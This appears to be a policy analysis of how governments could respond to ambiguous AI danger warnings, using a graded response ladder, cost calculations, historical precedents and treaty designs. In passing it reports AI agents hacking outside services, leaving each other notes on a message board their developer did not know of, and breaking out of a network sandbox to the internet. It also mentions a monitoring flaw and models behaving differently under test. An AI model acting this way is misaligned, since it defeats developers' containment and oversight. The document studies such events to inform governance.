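A government that can't tell whether a warning is real should usually start with measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo, and find out more in the meantime. This works only if better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does. Some actions, such as publishing a powerful model's weights, are irreversible, so governments should be willing to delay them on weaker evidence.

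### A response ladder for AI

A **response ladder** is a series of measures ordered by severity, with conditions for moving up and down. American bank regulators use one to tighten restrictions as a bank's capital falls, and China sorts AI incidents into four levels. The ladder below is one possible version for frontier models.

| Rung | Evidence needed | Main cost | Time to undo | Move up if | Move down if |
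|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify and demand data | One credible report or strange test result | Staff time | Nothing to undo | Checks confirm the report, or the developer refuses access | Checks find a harmless explanation |
| 2. Raise monitoring and security | A danger that testers can't rule out | Computing power and engineering | Days | Monitors find more cases, or safeguards fail a test | Several months pass without a confirmed case |
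| 3. Limit release or use | Tests show a dangerous capability, or people get round the safeguards | Lost sales and services | Hours or days for a hosted model | Approved users misuse the model, or the danger exists inside the company too | Outside testers try to break the new safeguards and fail |
| 4. Cap training scale | Problems grow with scale faster than safeguards improve | Slower progress, and ground lost to rivals without a cap | Weeks | Smaller models show the same problem | Safeguards work on a model at the cap |
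| 5. Pause | A model gets past its containment, or nobody can explain what it did | Idle chips and delayed benefits | Days, if the developer saved its progress | The cause stays unknown, or containment fails again | The developer fixes the cause and the fix survives simulated attacks |
| 6. Shut down | Serious harm is happening or close, and milder measures won't stop it | All users lose the service | Hours, if the developer kept the weights | – | A corrected version passes outside tests |

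The first step, demanding data from the developer, can change what a warning seems to mean. The break-in at Hugging Face looked at first like a single failure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, and that OpenAI's agents had left each other notes for months on a message board the company didn't know about. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A demand for data should therefore include logs the developer has not yet read.

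The second rung is feasible but takes extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

The American government has already used the third rung informally. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and open access one customer at a time. That same month it used the sixth rung on Fable, which Anthropic had to switch off for everyone. Under a published ladder, officials would have had to explain why a staggered release was enough for one model and not for the other.

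The best order of these steps depends on the danger. If a model could help amateurs make a weapon, keeping it from the public removes most of the risk. If it might escape while its developer is still training it, limiting its release barely reduces the risk, and officials should go directly from monitoring to a cap on training computation or to a pause. The cap is as easy to get around as any other limit on training computation. It makes most sense when a problem seems to get worse with scale and researchers still need smaller models to study.

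For each level of response, governments need to set conditions for easing it that a developer can realistically meet. Nobody could meet the condition "prove that the model is safe," but a company can plan for "outside testers try for two weeks to break the safeguards and fail."

### When is a temporary restriction worth its cost?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is dangerous with probability 0.3. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the loss is $50 billion. A permanent halt prevents that loss but costs the country $20 billion in forgone benefits. Doing nothing costs 0.3 × 50 = $15 billion on average, which is less than the cost of halting. If these were the only choices, the government should do nothing.

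A temporary restriction gives the government a third choice. It could restrict the model for two months at a cost of $3 billion, test it, and halt it only if the danger is real. With a perfect test, the average cost is

3 + 0.3 × 20 = $9 billion.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| The model is | Test result | Probability | What follows | Average cost ($ billion) |
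|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Flagged | 0.24 | Halt, costing 20 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous | Passed | 0.06 | Loss of 50 | 3.0 |
| Safe | Flagged | 0.07 | Unnecessary halt, costing 20 | 1.4 |
| Safe | Passed | 0.63 | Nothing | 0 |

These add up to $9.2 billion, and the restriction brings the total to $12.2 billion, still less than the cost of doing nothing. If the restriction cost $6 billion, the total would be $15.2 billion, and the ladder would cost more than doing nothing. The break-even cost of the restriction is $5.8 billion, which is the **option value** of waiting in this example, the most it is worth paying to decide later with the test result in hand.

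The test can justify a delay only because its result can change the decision. Under the *C*/*L* rule, a halt makes sense when the chance of danger is above 20/50, or 40%. A positive result raises the chance from 30% to 77%, which is enough to justify a halt, and a negative result lowers it to 9%.

The same numbers also give the range of probabilities over which a warning counts as ambiguous. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the $3 billion restriction followed by the test costs 5 + 24*p* billion dollars on average. This is cheaper than doing nothing when *p* is above about 19%, and cheaper than an immediate halt when *p* is below about 62%. If the restriction costs $6 billion, the range shrinks to between 31% and 50%, so the case for temporary measures depends heavily on their cost.

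The best response also depends on how bad the worst case is. If the possible loss were above $180 billion, an immediate halt would be cheaper even at a probability of 0.3, because the test misses one dangerous model in five. For a catastrophic danger, a government would need a much better test before it could rely on testing instead of halting immediately.

### What nobody can undo

The calculation assumes that the government can still halt the model after the test. That is roughly true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It stops being true when:

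- a developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them
- the model copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control
- someone publishes a dangerous method that the model found, such as a way to break common encryption
- a rival trains its own model on the answers of a public one, since that copy remains after the original goes offline

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974): whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Later generations can't undo the development, but land left alone can still be developed later. Arrow and Fisher showed that when better information is coming, this difference is a reason to wait, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

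For AI, this supports a strict rule about publishing the weights of a frontier model. A government could require developers to give 60 days' notice and extend the wait if even one warning is unresolved. Most users would lose little, because they could use the model over the internet in the meantime. The delay would mostly hurt researchers and companies that need their own copy, and they have a fair complaint if the wait keeps growing.

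Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a delayed model would have sped up medical research, some patients will die who might have lived. A company may lose its lead for good, and foreign customers who switch to another supplier may never return. Winter and Bullock add the risk of locking in badly designed rules. Governments should count these losses when they consider a restriction, because if they count only the irreversible harms from AI, waiting will always look wise.

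Governments should also avoid making their own measures irreversible. An order to shut down a model could require the developer to store the weights under heavy security instead of deleting them, so that the order can be reversed. Stored weights can still be stolen, however, so deletion may be better when officials are confident that a model is dangerous.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists faced an ambiguous warning in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. One planned experiment would have put genes from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and nobody knew whether bacteria carrying its genes could spread cancer.

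In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria the ability to make new toxins or resist antibiotics, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Almost all researchers seem to have complied, although the letter had no legal force.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced it with a graded system. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued similar guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory security.

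Later evidence was mostly reassuring. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments.

The biologists started close to the strictest restrictions and relaxed them as they learned more. This approach suits a danger that nobody understands yet, provided the pause is short and covers only the worrying work. The restrictions were easier to relax because they were an agency's guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so nobody had to repeal a law when the risk turned out to be small.

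It was also an easy case in some respects. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most belonged to universities with no product to sell. A scientist who waited lost a few months and perhaps a discovery, whereas an AI company that waits may lose billions of dollars. Even so, some participants came to regret the episode. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later argued that the scientists had raised an alarm about a danger they had no evidence for.

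### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Tests found a swine flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught it, but nobody found an outbreak elsewhere.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million for it. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme on 16 December after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies several hundred extra cases.

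The next health secretary asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticises experts who were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and officials who paid too little attention to their institutions' long-term credibility. Its most useful lesson is that a government can make decisions in stages. In March the government had to decide whether to start making vaccine, because production would take months. It could have decided later whether to inject anyone, but Ford announced both decisions together.

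Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the vaccine advisory committee, raised the more limited option of stockpiling the vaccine. He also wanted to know what evidence would make his colleagues change course, but nobody specified any. No further outbreak appeared between March and October, and there was no plan for how that should affect the programme.

Officials had a serious reason for rejecting the stockpile. Influenza can cross the country in weeks, and they feared a second outbreak would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. If they were right, waiting would have led to more deaths in a real pandemic. But the argument was stronger in March, when they knew about one outbreak and little else, than in October, after six months without another. As a compromise, they could have stockpiled most of the vaccine, prepared the clinics, and started by vaccinating the people at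 greatest risk.

An AI ladder should include Alexander's question for every rung. Before ordering a cap or a pause, officials should write down what they would have to learn in the next 30 days to take a stronger measure, and what would make them stop.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood planners use a ladder that covers more than a century. The Thames Barrier, in operation since 1982, protects the city from storm surges, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. For its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan, the Environment Agency mainly assumed that water levels would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but its worst case was 2.7 metres. Defences built for the smaller rise might fail, while preparing for the worst case might waste billions of pounds.

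Under the plan, published in 2012, the agency can raise walls, create areas for storing floodwater, improve the Barrier or build a new one. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. For each option, planners estimated the water level at which the city would need it and how long construction would take, then counted back to the date when work must start. Planners call this an **adaptive pathway**, a sequence of measures that can change as the evidence changes.

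The plan has already changed once in response to evidence. The 2023 update brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also brought forward the target date for choosing the long-term option by about ten years, to 2040.

Counting back from the threshold would work for AI as well. Suppose a government wants a release limit in place when models can complete 12-hour cyber tasks, and needs 60 days to prepare it. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows by about a third in 60 days, so officials should start preparing when models can complete nine-hour tasks. In practice they would need a larger margin, because a single new model can be well above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was.

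The comparison is limited because AI develops faster than the sea rises. Sea levels rise by a few millimetres a year, so planners need a full review only once a decade. AI risk is also harder to measure than sea level, because some models behave differently during tests.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the second half of 2026 are the best evidence so far about the stronger responses to a warning. The first pause affected **reinforcement learning**, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any AI development for safety reasons.

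| | First pause, announced 18 August | Second pause, September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra had Critical hacking abilities | On 20 September an agent found a gap in a network filter and reached the public internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
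| What continued | Smaller training runs and work on products | Work on less capable models |
| Terms for restarting | For the largest planned run, working safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further simulated attacks |
| Result | Some training resumed, but the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

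The September terms were better because someone could check them. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once the agent reached it, the argument failed, and OpenAI knew what it had to repair. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out, and it fixed more flaws it hadn't known about that they found. The condition for the largest run in August, "more evidence" of good behaviour, leaves much more room for judgement.

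In both cases OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met the terms. Reuters reports that in a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published.

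OpenAI also did less than its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. Forlini describes the framework as committing the company to pause a model's development at the Critical level. OpenAI judged on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, but some Astra training and testing continued under the strictest safeguards. That may well have been sensible, since it allowed researchers to study the model, but it also shows why "pause" needs to be defined before anyone is required to pause.

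The second pause tested a rule OpenAI had just announced, under which staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. In September the alarm came quickly, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours, according to Antipov's *Агент OpenAI сам нашёл дыру в песочнице и вышел во внешний интернет* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had a system to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes most of the technical delay. People may still take time to decide whether to give the order, though training jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect a connection to the internet.

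OpenAI also used the third rung on 28 September, when it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An ambiguous warning would then count against continuing, because the developer would have to explain it first, whereas the ladder above requires officials to have some evidence before they can stop anything.

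As far as outsiders can tell, these pauses cost less than many people might expect. Experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That estimate excludes engineering work and delayed research, and OpenAI has described the overall cost only as "great".

### Is a ladder too slow?

If each of the five steps from verification to shutdown took 30 days, the whole process would take 150 days. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time if AISI's trend continued. A model that was hiding its abilities could also use the earlier steps to prepare.

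The earlier calculation shows when this objection succeeds. If the possible loss is $100 billion instead of $50 billion, the $3 billion restriction with the imperfect test costs $15.2 billion on average, compared with $20 billion for an immediate halt. But this assumes no harm happens during the restriction. If more than a quarter of dangerous models would do their damage before the test result arrived, the immediate halt would be cheaper.

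So the objection holds for fast dangers but is rather weak for slow ones. Officials can answer much of it by starting on the rung that fits the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Like the biologists in 1974, it stopped first and sorted the safe work from the risky work afterwards, examining each job separately and letting some resume. A government could do the same if it had the legal power and had already drafted the orders. It would also need some confidence that it could end the pause quickly, because a strict measure that is slow to undo loses the advantage of being temporary.

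### Do false alarms wear out trust?

Research on weather warnings partly supports this worry. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Crying Wolf*, by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), found little sign of this effect among people in South Carolina who were ordered to evacuate before two hurricanes that then missed them. Most did not treat the first false alarm as a major reason to ignore the second warning.

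People near a tornado can ignore a warning they don't trust, but an AI company would have to obey an order whether or not it trusted the government. The loss of trust would instead lead to lawsuits, lobbying and votes by legislators to repeal the law. The cybersecurity experts' letter against the Fable order in June is a small example.

A ladder reduces the number of false alarms that lead to drastic action. In the worked example, an immediate halt would be unnecessary 70% of the time, compared with about 23% for a halt ordered after the imperfect test. The lowest rungs would produce more false alarms, but a data request that proves unnecessary is a nuisance to the developer and hardly visible to the public. Officials should still publish how each alarm turned out, partly because people may forgive a mistake more easily when the government admits it.

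### Temporary measures that last too long or end too soon

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, as America's long-running emergency declarations show. Officials have a personal reason to keep restrictions, since voters will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice the benefits they missed because a model was never released.

AI companies mostly face the opposite pressure. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such pauses will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August. The two companies also interpreted that summer's incidents differently. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary,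 but in November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

The American government has shown little wish to decide when OpenAI should stop or restart training. In September President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, and for now it will make those decisions itself.

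Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a slowdown should give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than last a fixed period. This is better than setting an arbitrary end date, which might come before anyone has fixed the problem. But a company can decide it has had enough time whenever a rival releases a better model, and a cautious official can decide that no amount is enough.

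A government could combine an end date with a test the developer must pass. The model clause in the section on conditional legislation provides the end date, with its 30-day delay and limited renewals. For the pause and the shutdown, where a premature restart could be disastrous, the developer would also have to show an outside evaluator that it had met the restart terms before the measure could end. If the evaluator still hadn't finished when the last renewal ran out, the legislature would have to decide what happens next.

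## Can states agree on a joint response before a crisis?

States have agreed on joint responses in advance, but mostly on ones that demand little of them, such as warning each other of accidents or maintaining a hotline between leaders. Earlier drafts and proposals helped governments reach agreements within months of Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, though the same governments had not adopted those proposals before the crises. The United States and China have discussed "joint guardrails" for AI, but no treaty obliges them to act when a model crosses a threshold.

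### Off-the-shelf agreements

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis may finally make international rules on AI politically possible. The London think tank therefore wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now, so they don't have to start negotiating from scratch during an emergency.

The paper sets three conditions for an agreement drafted before a crisis. States must already agree on its core, including its scope, main obligations and wording, and roughly on how to handle a state that breaks it. The draft must be modular, so that states can use the sections that fit the crisis. A section on AI-designed pathogens, for example, would be little use after an AI-driven financial crash. The draft should also rely on existing enforcement bodies. States could settle the text without signing it and leave disputes about cost and sovereignty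 for later. That makes drafting easier, but those disputes seem the most likely to stop governments from adopting the agreement when they need it.

Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft was written years before other countries were ready to support it. This shows that a good draft can still be adopted years later, but it is weak evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster preceded Kigali and the parties were already meeting every year.

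Chatham House compares three past crises. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had ways to work together. COVID-19 was at least as urgent, but governments argued about its origin and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software infected over 200,000 computers in a day, led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks. Few international rules followed because, according to Chatham House, no institution had jurisdiction. The AI incidents of 2026 look more like WannaCry than the other two crises.

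### What the drafts did after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, states had adopted one convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and another on helping each other afterwards.

| Date | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
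| 21 May 1986 | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) orders drafts | 25 |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 states negotiate the texts | 86–111 |
| 26 September | The IAEA's members adopt both conventions | 153 |
| 27 October | The Early Notification Convention enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | The Assistance Convention enters into force | 306 |

Under the first convention, if an accident may affect other countries, a state must "forthwith" tell them what happened, when and where. It must then send them the data they need to protect people. Each state names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent just by signing. Argentina's expert objected to such easy terms, but they avoided the wait for ratifications, which can delay a treaty for years.

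IAEA members had been working on these subjects for two decades. In the 1960s they gave up on a binding agreement about emergency assistance, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that neighbouring countries could adopt. Members returned to the idea of a treaty after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They expected it to take a long time, so they started with advisory guidelines that negotiators might later use, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The guidelines on assistance came out in 1984 and those on notification in 1985, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*.

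The record of the negotiations, in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), suggests that this preparation saved a good deal of drafting. The agency's staff gave the experts draft conventions, which the Australian expert called "invaluable", and the experts finished in 26 days. But the American expert pointed out that his government had proposed such conventions in 1981 and that other countries had not been ready for them until the previous few months. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into conventions had still taken considerable political will.

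Other negotiations after Chernobyl show that having an existing text is not enough for quick agreement. Negotiators on compensation for nuclear damage could start from treaties already in force, the first of which dated from the 1960s, but revising them and adding new ones took from 1988 to 2004. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994. Governments probably agreed on notification quickly because it required so little of them. The guidelines may have saved months, but only the accident made governments willing to agree.

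The speed also left weaknesses in the convention. The duty to notify applies to an accident that "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state, and the country where the accident happens makes that judgement first. Experts from Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained that the phrase was undefined. The Dutch expert would have preferred an explicit test that counted any accident that led to extensive emergency measures outside the plant in its home country, but the convention has no such test. It also does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may choose to. The United States had opposed any mention of these accidents until the day before the final session.

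People who draft an AI agreement in calm times should therefore spend most of their effort on the trigger, which negotiators in a hurry are likely to leave vague. A version of the Dutch test would suit AI well. If an incident is serious enough for a government to activate its own emergency plan, it should have to tell the other governments.

### The hotline

The direct line between Washington and Moscow has a similar history. By July 1962, both governments had proposed better communication between their leaders, but the Soviet Union had done so only as part of a plan for general disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In December, the United States suggested agreeing on such measures separately from disarmament, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, according to EUCOM, the American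 military command in Europe.

The US-Soviet hotline is better evidence for modular agreements than Kigali is, because two rivals in the middle of an arms race took one useful piece out of a stalled disarmament plan. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is also a model of practical detail. It specifies the teleprinters, the cable route through London and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, the language of each side's messages and who pays for what. It doesn't list the situations in which leaders should use the line, because the United States thought this unnecessary and perhaps undesirable.

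During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States sent messages over the Washington–Moscow hotline to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. But a hotline only helps if the other side is willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

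### The Iran snapback

The **snapback** of United Nations sanctions on Iran committed states to a costly response, unlike the conventions adopted after Chernobyl or the hotline. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without a Russian or Chinese veto.

The solution was to require a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, instead of a vote to restore them. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. Unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically. Vetoing that resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back, and no country could use a veto to prevent their return. Diplomats also didn't have to draft new sanctions, because the measures were already in six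 earlier resolutions.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes out of fifteen. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months also failed with four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September (GMT). The European Union restored its own sanctions the next day, including a ban on importing Iranian oil.

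The mechanism worked as its designers intended, at least on paper. Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. In October, they and Iran declared that the whole resolution had expired. The Council could restore the sanctions over their objections, but it had no practical way to make two of its permanent members enforce them. Iran did not return to compliance either, and it abandoned an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA a few weeks earlier.

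An earlier dispute was over which countries could trigger the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 but still tried to use the snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said it no longer could, and almost every government ignored the American announcement that sanctions were back.

Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but the Europeans didn't trigger the snapback until seven weeks before their right to use it expired. The expiry date seems to have forced the decision. They had reasons to wait, since a threat loses its value once someone carries it out, but an automatic response doesn't help much if governments can take six years to start it.

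A snapback for AI would be harder to agree on than the one in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Russia and China agreed to automatic penalties on Iran, but an AI version would have to bind the United States and China themselves. The most plausible arrangement is probably a trade in which the United States relaxes its controls on selling advanced chips to China in return for safety inspections, and the controls return automatically if inspectors lose access.

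### What states have promised on AI

A lot of what governments describe as agreement on AI is either voluntary or was only spoken.

| Commitment | Form | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Published text, with 16 companies at first | Severe risk above a threshold that each company sets | Do not develop or release the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |
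| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Published text from 27 countries and the EU | None, only a plan to work on thresholds | None |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Each government's own summary of the meeting | None | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | American announcement | An AI incident | Communication |
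| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Remarks by President Trump | None given | None given |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary | None | People always take part |

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit come closest to linking a trigger to a response, but they are voluntary, and companies have revised the policies meant to carry them out. The ministers at Seoul hoped to develop thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

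Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). To make the channel useful, the two governments need to write down the kinds of details the hotline memorandum contained, such as who keeps each end running and how messages reach the leaders. They also need to define an incident. The hotline didn't need a definition because leaders in 1963 knew what a military crisis was, but an official in Beijing might reasonably wonder whether an AI agent that submits incomplete visa forms is worth a message to Washington.

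After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, without giving details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The accounts are compatible, but that principle is too broad for officials to act on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military decisions, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included his point. Spoken promises can still give officials permission to keep negotiating. However, either side can later deny having made them, and they leave it largely unclear what would count as a breach.

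The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, whose first meeting was planned for July 2026. Both could help states reach a common view of the evidence. According to UN Today, a binding global regime isn't imminent, and a coalition of major powers with shared thresholds and incident reports is more realistic. The talks on autonomous weapons support that view, since they took 13 years to reach the point of drafting rules.

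### Red lines

An international red line is something that states agree no AI system should do, or that no one should do with AI. Scientists have gone further than governments on red lines. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed five. Under their proposal, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers about these abilities.

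In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments had not done so.

The Beijing statement says that no system should be *able* to carry out such cyberattacks on its own. By that wording, OpenAI's Astra arguably crossed a red line in September, when the company rated it Critical for hacking. No government had promised to act if that happened. If the line covers only attacks that cause serious losses, the break-ins of 2026 may not have crossed it. Chatham House suggests attaching a specific protocol to each line, so that crossing it triggers a set response, such as a duty to report when AI helps someone design a biological weapon.

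### Treaties that start on a trigger

Some proposals go beyond reporting and would let an international body stop AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". When a developer's training run passed a set amount of computation, auditors would examine the model and the company's security and management. If they found the risk unacceptable, an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work.

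*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, which it presents as an end goal that countries would reach in stages. The treaty would limit AI development from the start, without waiting for a trigger, until people could develop superintelligence safely. It could still serve as a ready-made agreement, because a government that rejects it today might want it after a disaster.

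The table sets these beside an illustrative treaty modelled on the snapback.

| | Conditional safety treaty | Superintelligence agreement | Snapback version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the limits | An audit finds unacceptable risk | The treaty enters into force | Any member gives notice, with evidence, that a model has crossed a red line |
| Who decides | Network of safety institutes | The members, when they join | Joint evaluators report within 14 days, and members may then vote to stop the limits |
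| What follows | A pause in development | Limits on advanced AI development | After 30 days, the same temporary cap on training for every member |
| Main weakness | States must give foreign officials power over their companies | States must accept the cost before a crisis | One member can start a costly process |

The conditional safety treaty relies on an international network of AI institutes that barely exists, though the proposal looks moderate. Even Britain's institute can't compel a company to share a model, and China was not a founding member of the network. Chatham House also favours the network, but would use it for advice and rapid-response teams, and would have allied countries go first. This is more realistic, but an arrangement among allies would leave out China, whose cooperation matters most to the United States.

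During the 30-day wait in the snapback version, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about 16% if AISI's trend continued. That delay seems tolerable for a cap on training, but it would be far too long if a model had already escaped. In that case, governments would need to use emergency powers at home and contact each other by telephone.

### Would rivals believe each other?

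A Chinese warning about an American model might be sincere, or it might be an attempt to slow the United States down. In the earlier example of an imperfect test, a positive result raised the probability of danger from 5% to 30%. Suppose that a rival catches the same 80% of dangerous models but, because it wants a pause, raises the alarm about 40% of the safe ones instead of 10%. Its warning then raises the probability only to

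(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 10%.

Joint testing would help, as would giving states a reason not to raise false alarms. The cap in the snapback version therefore applies to every member, so a state that knowingly raised a false alarm would have to stop its own training too. A state that was behind and had less to lose might still raise one, so the evaluators' report is essential.

### Would they gain by waiting?

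Even if both governments believe a warning, each may prefer the other to pause. Suppose that a joint pause costs each country *C* and prevents an expected loss of *pL* to each. A country that cheats avoids the cost of the pause and gains *g* for every month until the other catches it, after *T* months. But its cheating brings back the whole risk. It does better to keep its promise if

*gT* + *C* < *pL*.

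With invented values of *p* = 0.2, *L* = $50 billion, *C* = $3 billion and *g* = $2 billion a month, the pause holds if each side can detect cheating within three and a half months. If *p* is only 0.1, they must detect it within one month. If *p* is 0.05, even instant detection isn't enough, because the pause costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Verification therefore has to be fast, though not perfect, and it has to be faster when the evidence of danger is weaker.

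The formula also assumes that the other country is pausing. If a government expects its rival to continue, its own pause prevents nothing, so both may continue even though both would prefer to stop. An advance agreement can help by setting the day on which everyone stops.

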